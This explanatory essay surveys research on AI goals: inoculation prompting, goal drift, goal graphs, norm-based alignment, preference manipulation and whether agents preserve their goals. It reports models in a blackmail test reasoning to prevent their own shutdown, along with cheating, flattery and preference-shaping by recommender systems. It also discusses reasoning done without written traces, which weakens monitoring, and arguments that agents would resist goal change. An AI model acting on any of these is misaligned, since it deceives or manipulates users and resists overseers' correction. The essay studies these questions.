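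If surprise is what matters, the instructions that most strongly bring out the unwanted behaviour before training should work best. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of their five comparisons, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the requests led the untrained model to cheat, but they still worked. A request might make cheating less surprising without making it common enough to notice. Small changes in wording also had large effects that are hard to explain this way. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

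Finding a suitable instruction can also be hard. The prompts in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the requested harmful behaviour, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings was an instruction to play a wicked adviser.

The model may instead learn the unwanted behaviour but connect it to a cue. Tan and colleagues could bring the hostility back with a short prompt about code security that they hadn't used in training. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

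A model might also infer what kind of assistant would write the training answers. Tan and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment with answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They propose that the model interpreted these answers as signs of ill will, and that calling the assistant evil accounted for the ill will, so there was less need for training to change the model's general character.

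### What the same behaviour leaves undecided

These results don't contradict the formal account of when two rewards are equivalent. The two objectives produced different results, but they specify the same behaviour only if behaviour means the answers alone. A policy defines what to do in each situation, and the instruction is part of the situation. Giving Spanish answers after a request for Spanish is therefore a different task from giving them after no request, just as going left under a green lamp and going left under a red one were different steps for the robot that had to repeat its choice.

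But a developer can't predict from that account what a model will learn. When the training examples include the Spanish instruction, a model that always answers in Spanish fits them perfectly, and so does one that uses Spanish only on request. The examples don't cover conversations without the instruction, so the model's behaviour there depends on its existing tendencies and how training changes them. The CoinRun levels were also consistent with more than one goal for the agents. As with the commuter who walks to work, an observer can tell the candidate goals apart only in a situation where they lead to different behaviour.

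### Losing track of a goal, or following it too closely

When a goal exists only in a prompt, an agent can lose track of it during a long task. In a 2025 technical report, Arike and colleagues found some goal drift in every model they tested. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. That model dates from 2024, and agents now take on much longer tasks, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2026 as further evidence that agents drift from their original objective over many turns.

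An agent can also keep to its assigned goal and behave badly because of it. In the blackmail test, some models reasoned that they had to prevent their shutdown because their main goal was to serve American interests. Measuring drift would not reveal this problem. Anthropic describes a similar problem, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

In both cases, developers have relied partly on models' written reasoning to see which goal a model is pursuing. That reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

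### A stored record of what people want

Molinaro and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose keeping users' goals in a permanent record that both people and AI systems can read and edit. An assistant usually sees a request but not the purpose behind it. If a manager asks for a summary of a report, the best summary depends on whether it is for a meeting, a proposal or a new colleague. Under the proposal, each goal has an entry that answers seven questions:

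| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What? | A two-page summary of the clinic's accounts |
| Who? | The finance manager |
| Who else? | The board, most of whom haven't read the accounts |
| When? | Before Thursday's meeting |
| Where? | The shared budget folder |
| Why? | To win approval for a second clinic |
| How? | Check the figures, write a draft, ask a colleague to review it |

Answering "why" links a goal to larger goals, and answering "how" links it to smaller ones. A task can serve several goals, and a goal can have several alternative tasks, so the links form a graph rather than a tree. Each entry also records whether the goal is still active, how it has changed, and whether a person wrote it or the system inferred it.

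Molinaro and colleagues want the system to suggest goals and people to approve or correct them, because neither is reliable alone. People often leave out objectives they later recognise as important. A system can study someone's messages and documents, but these show what the person has done rather than what they want to happen next. In one study Molinaro and colleagues cite, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written goals that were equally relevant and better worded.

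For each request, the assistant would look up only the relevant goals and show the user any assumption that greatly affects its answer. If two readings of the request led to very different actions, it would ask which one the user meant. As the work continued, it could point out that a goal seemed out of date and suggest a change.

In Abel and Ho's terms, the graph gives goals a form but only part of a meaning. It can show that two goals conflict, but it has no rule for ranking the ways to resolve the conflict, so the model or the user has to rank them. Markov reward provides such a rule, but it can't record why someone wants something.

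The proposal draws on research into some of its parts, such as inferring goals from on-screen activity and letting people and agents edit a shared plan, but Molinaro and colleagues don't test the whole system. Keeping the entries up to date could take users a lot of time, and an employer could use the record to monitor staff. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that an agent can have an accurate description of a goal and still not act on it, so they describe the graph as infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution.

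### Choosing a goal from what a system has already learned

Writers on AI alignment forums have proposed that developers let a system learn about the world by any method that works, such as predicting text, then find a suitable concept among those it has learned and make that its goal. Developers would no longer have to create the concept through rewards.

One version, by Steve Byrnes, is for agents with a part that predicts reward. The developer would get the agent to think about the chosen concept, then strengthen the connections from the active units to the part that predicts reward. Another, by John Wentworth, is for networks that search through plans internally. The developer would redirect that search towards the concept. A third is for agents built around a language model. The developer states the goal in words and relies on the model's existing understanding of them.

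Supporters argue that learning by prediction should produce better concepts than learning from rewards, because each observation carries much more information than a single score. They also think that choosing a goal directly makes a system less likely to learn a different one by accident.

The main objection is that the system's concept may not match the developer's. The two could agree in familiar situations but differ in new ones, and further learning could change the system's concept after the developer has chosen it. Supporters acknowledge this problem, and some therefore prefer a modest goal, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, so that people can correct mistakes.

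The first two versions also require developers to identify concepts inside a network. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand how networks work, but Lindsey writes that it now focuses on research that can help with safety sooner. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

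A trained model may not yet have the concept its developer wants. If the coin is always at the end of the level, training does little to make a CoinRun agent represent the two separately. The developer would first have to train it on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

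## What has to stay fixed when goals can be redesigned

In CoinRun, a developer can move the coin around so that an agent learns to tell the coin from the end of the level, but the developer already knows which of the two the agent should pursue. Judging one way of writing a goal to be better than another seems to require this kind of knowledge. If so, the standard of comparison is itself a goal that someone takes as given, and the goal-design view still depends on a fixed goal, one step further back.

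The formal work fits this objection. Abel and colleagues study what reward can express by varying the reward while holding the designer's task fixed. In the reward design problem, the designer's score likewise stays fixed while the agent's reward varies. Abel and Ho describe redesign as a search for new forms that keep a target meaning, and that meaning might come from an "extrinsic goal".

The objection is right that anyone comparing two rewards has to hold something constant while doing so. It doesn't follow that the same thing must stay constant in every comparison. Something held constant in one comparison could be changed in a later one, as long as something else is held constant then.

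The standard for judging goals can also be partial. The maze designer could reject a reward of +1 for escaping because an escape in ten thousand steps gets the same reward as an escape in ten, without having decided how much battery power a saved step is worth. A partial standard can rule out bad goals, but it doesn't always determine which of the remaining goals is best.

Designers can revise their standards too. A designer who watches the robot break a wall may realise that they care about walls, and correct a general rule to fit that case. Later they may decide that breaking a cheap panel is fine in a fire, and correct their first reaction to fit a more general aim. A standard that changes after every disappointing result can't be used to test anything, so it is safer to keep it fixed during a trial and reconsider it between trials.

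A standard can also be a procedure. Two flatmates who disagree about how clean the kitchen should be might still agree that they must both consent to the cleaning robot's settings. Somebody has to choose the procedure, so something is still fixed, but people who want different results can accept the same procedure.

### Beginning with the form or with the meaning

Abel and Ho leave open whether an account of goals should begin with their form or their meaning. Reinforcement learning has mostly begun with form. The designer adopts reward as the language for goals, then works out which behaviour a given reward favours. This makes goals easy to compute with, but the designer has to do without any goal that reward can't express.

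A language can also force its users to say things. Abel and Ho mention that speakers of Turkic languages must always specify, through a grammatical form, how they learned a fact. Similarly, a designer using reward has to give every step a number, which settles comparisons they may have no view on.

A designer can instead begin with meaning, first saying which behaviour is better than which and then looking for a language that can express those preferences. The designer then doesn't have to change the preferences to fit the language, but they may be too long to write down. For the earlier environment with 20 states and three actions, a reward that depends on the state and action needs 60 numbers, while a full ranking of the deterministic policies would fill about 13 gigabytes. Abel and Ho expect that an account that starts from preferences would have to deal with description length and computational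 difficulty, which researchers have so far largely left out.

Either way, the designer still needs to know whose preferences should count, and why.

### Norms that suit a system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, because people form them from their values and reasons. Expected utility theory describes how to satisfy preferences consistently, but not which preferences to have. The paper instead proposes aligning each AI system with norms that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

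Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who compare a language model's answers for training usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than which answer they would personally like. Their choices are therefore evidence about a norm. The distinction matters when a developer combines many people's judgments. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, most may say yes, but that doesn't show whether copying the stories is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

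In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values. It helps with a hard choice, such as between careers, without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others.

An assistant that maximises a single total could fall short of this ideal even if it has a suitable reward for each task. Suppose it adds up its points over the year, earning up to 9 for checking spelling and up to 6 for preparing accounts. It then has a reason to steer its user towards spelling checks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such an assistant should have no preference between different schedules of tasks, much as Thornley's agents have none between runs of different lengths.

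People may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and that disagreement does little harm when a system affects only its own user. They also expect people to agree on a few principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. This last point is plausible, though people who agree to "avoid harm" may disagree once a system has to apply it. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because somebody has to estimate what people would agree to, and that estimate could be wrong or self-serving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that failing to agree is dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

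The regress also returns because negotiation needs a standard of fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two possible standards: that everyone gains relative to a fair starting point, or that nobody could reasonably reject the result. They lean towards the second but don't examine the question in detail. They also say that a good assistant allows values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but don't say where the boundary lies.

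### When a system changes what people want

That boundary matters because a system can influence the preferences by which people judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by adding the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual state of the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

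In their main example, a recommender system can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates seeing more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original views. Suppose that he rates doing nothing at 0 and that the system plans for three days:

| Whose ratings count | Show conspiracy theories every day | Do nothing |
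|---|---|---|
| The man as he is each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| The man as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| The man as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first row, so they can score higher by changing what their users want. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its finished answers is closer to the last row, and it rewards the chatbot for winning over the people who judge it. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

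Scoring by the man's original views gives the intuitively right answer here. But if he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Scoring by original preferences can also lead someone into a life they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and stay one, however unhappy he was.

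Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one day ahead has no reason to convert the man in the table, but it might choose clickbait, which gets attention today but reduces trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage harmful influence or rule out too much. One partial standard of their own requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system may choose any that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes, because the man's original self objects to everything else. The standard protects each of a person's possible selves from harm, but it often prevents the system from doing anything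 useful.

Changing the story can also reverse people's intuitions while the numbers stay the same. Suppose the table described a child who hates the idea of piano lessons until she takes one and enjoys it. Many people would then favour her later preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not reveal which preferences should count. Their examples assume that the system knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change, so better methods of learning preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences to serve.

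### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. They object that the partial standard of Carroll and colleagues would often recommend inaction, and that most other work covers which values should count but neglects how people form them.

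They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being as best it could estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system shouldn't set the layers against one another, for instance by helping someone earn more for their family through work that keeps them away from it.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not look back on the result with too much regret.
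- **Bounded influence.** The system may move preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not add to the factual errors behind a person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraints have to work together. Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect the man in the conspiracy example, since he approves of his conversion once it has happened. Epistemic integrity might, if the system can recognise that the theories are false.

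Kanwal and Tran write the limit on influence as:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

Δ(t) is the gap at time t between expected preferences with the system and expected preferences under a baseline, such as no intervention. B is a budget for the whole period. Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, a small lasting change can use as much of the budget as a large temporary one. Suppose a course leaves a pupil's liking for poetry 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Counted weekly, that uses 5 units of budget in 50 weeks, the same as a change of 0.5 that lasts ten weeks. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a system could open the largest permitted gap in a single step.

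The choice of baseline matters just as much. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would mean that the addiction counts as the normal course of events and recovery counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and say that their five constraints are normative choices that aren't uniquely correct. Their formulas are a sketch, and no experiments have yet shown whether anyone can measure a gap between preferences well enough to enforce a budget.

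### Would an agent keep its own goal?

In all these proposals, people decide whether to change a system's goal, even if the system has influenced them. An agent that could rewrite its own goal would probably judge the alternatives by the goal it already had, which is the usual argument that a capable agent would preserve its goal. Dearnaley, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that makes him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die.

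Dearnaley was answering the question *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, which the writer nostalgebraist posted in 2022. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can.) Many arguments about the danger of such systems assume that a final goal directs all the system's other abilities and that nothing inside the system can change that goal. Nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect a goal "with no internal dynamics capable of updating it". An agent that already has such a goal will protect it, but that doesn't explain how the agent got it.

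Bensinger answered that goals may start out unstable and become stable, because agents with stable goals get more done. He compared an agent with changing goals to a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The woman wants to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. If the woman and the werewolf keep undoing each other's work, both waste effort. Each would rather make her own goal permanent, but both would gain from stability, so they might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise.

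Pope replied that learning systems acquire many values, each tied to certain situations, and that a system's existing values can give it reason to adopt new ones. Someone whose values are "don't steal" and "be nice" has little guidance for choosing a charity. They might try utilitarianism, notice that it conflicts with their other values in familiar situations, and then modify it, restrict it to charity or reject it. Pope thinks this process, which resembles moral philosophy, would be common among learning systems. But he thinks sufficiently intelligent parts of a system should settle on a joint policy that makes it act as if it had one utility function. He and Bensinger therefore disagree more about how open to revision such a system's values are along the way than about where it ends up.

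Pfau thought one could consistently believe that the first transformative systems won't have a single final goal but that sufficiently advanced ones will. Another contributor, TekhneMakre, doubted that the question matters much for safety, because a mind whose aims keep shifting would still seek resources and most other things that are useful for almost any aim.

Some philosophers reject the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) point out in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't irrational in this way. Someone who is saving for a boat and then stops wanting one isn't irrational to stop saving.

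This leaves room for agents whose goals give them a reason to resist change. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day. After the first day, it can switch to the goal of making staples, of which it could make 30 a day. Over two days, the totals are:

| How the agent scores its options | Keep the goal | Switch after day one |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Whatever it wants to make each day | 20 | 40 |

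The first agent refuses to switch and the second is eager to. Their scoring rules are the same as the two that count the man's original views or his views each day. Whether an agent protects its goal therefore depends on what the goal implies about later times, not on rationality alone. A developer who trains a system to care about distant results could unintentionally produce the first kind of agent.

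Dearnaley suggests that an agent could welcome correction if it treated its current objective as an estimate of what people want and updated that estimate as it learned. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that fetching coffee is worth +1, but sees a 5% chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that fetching coffee is worth −10²⁵. It then holds off and looks for a safe way to find out more. The Gandhi argument doesn't apply to these updates, because the agent regards a better-informed estimate as an improvement. The aim of doing what people want and the rule for learning what they want both stay fixed, so a mistake in either would be hard for the agent to correct.

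### Goals that no designer wrote

We can also look to biology for where the chain of standards ends, because animals have goals that nobody designed. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, trace the chain back from reward, which reinforcement learning takes as given. Some biologists explain reward by setpoints, the levels around which a body regulates things like temperature. They explain setpoints by evolution, but evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves.

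Hamidi and Deacon end the chain with thermodynamics. In their model of a minimal agent, one chemical process produces catalysts and another builds a container around them. Either process alone would use up what it needs and stop, but together they maintain the conditions for each other. The combined system can succeed or fail at persisting, regardless of what an observer wants from it. They contrast this with an artificial agent, whose standard of success comes from an engineer. Giving the agent a drive such as curiosity doesn't change where the standard comes from, since an engineer designs the drive too.

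In one account, an organism's goals have two levels. Its terminal goal is to persist long enough to reproduce, which it either achieves or doesn't. Its instrumental goals, such as finding food and controlling its temperature, serve the terminal goal, and many of them are limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that no single reward can represent either level. Instrumental goals can violate independence in the same way as the maze robot's limit on average battery use. For the terminal goal, they argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers. This second argument is less convincing because completeness concerns how one agent ranks its own options. Even if neither grass nor a grasshopper is better than the other, a grasshopper never has to choose which of the two to be.

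Hamidi and Deacon say that their minimal agent is a necessary part of a theory of agency but far from sufficient for a theory of human agency. We also can't decide whether to keep a goal by looking at where it came from. Evolution may explain why people crave sugar, but someone with diabetes still has good reason to resist the craving. Giving AI systems the terminal goal of living things could be dangerous, since an agent whose final aim was to persist would have a reason to resist being shut down.
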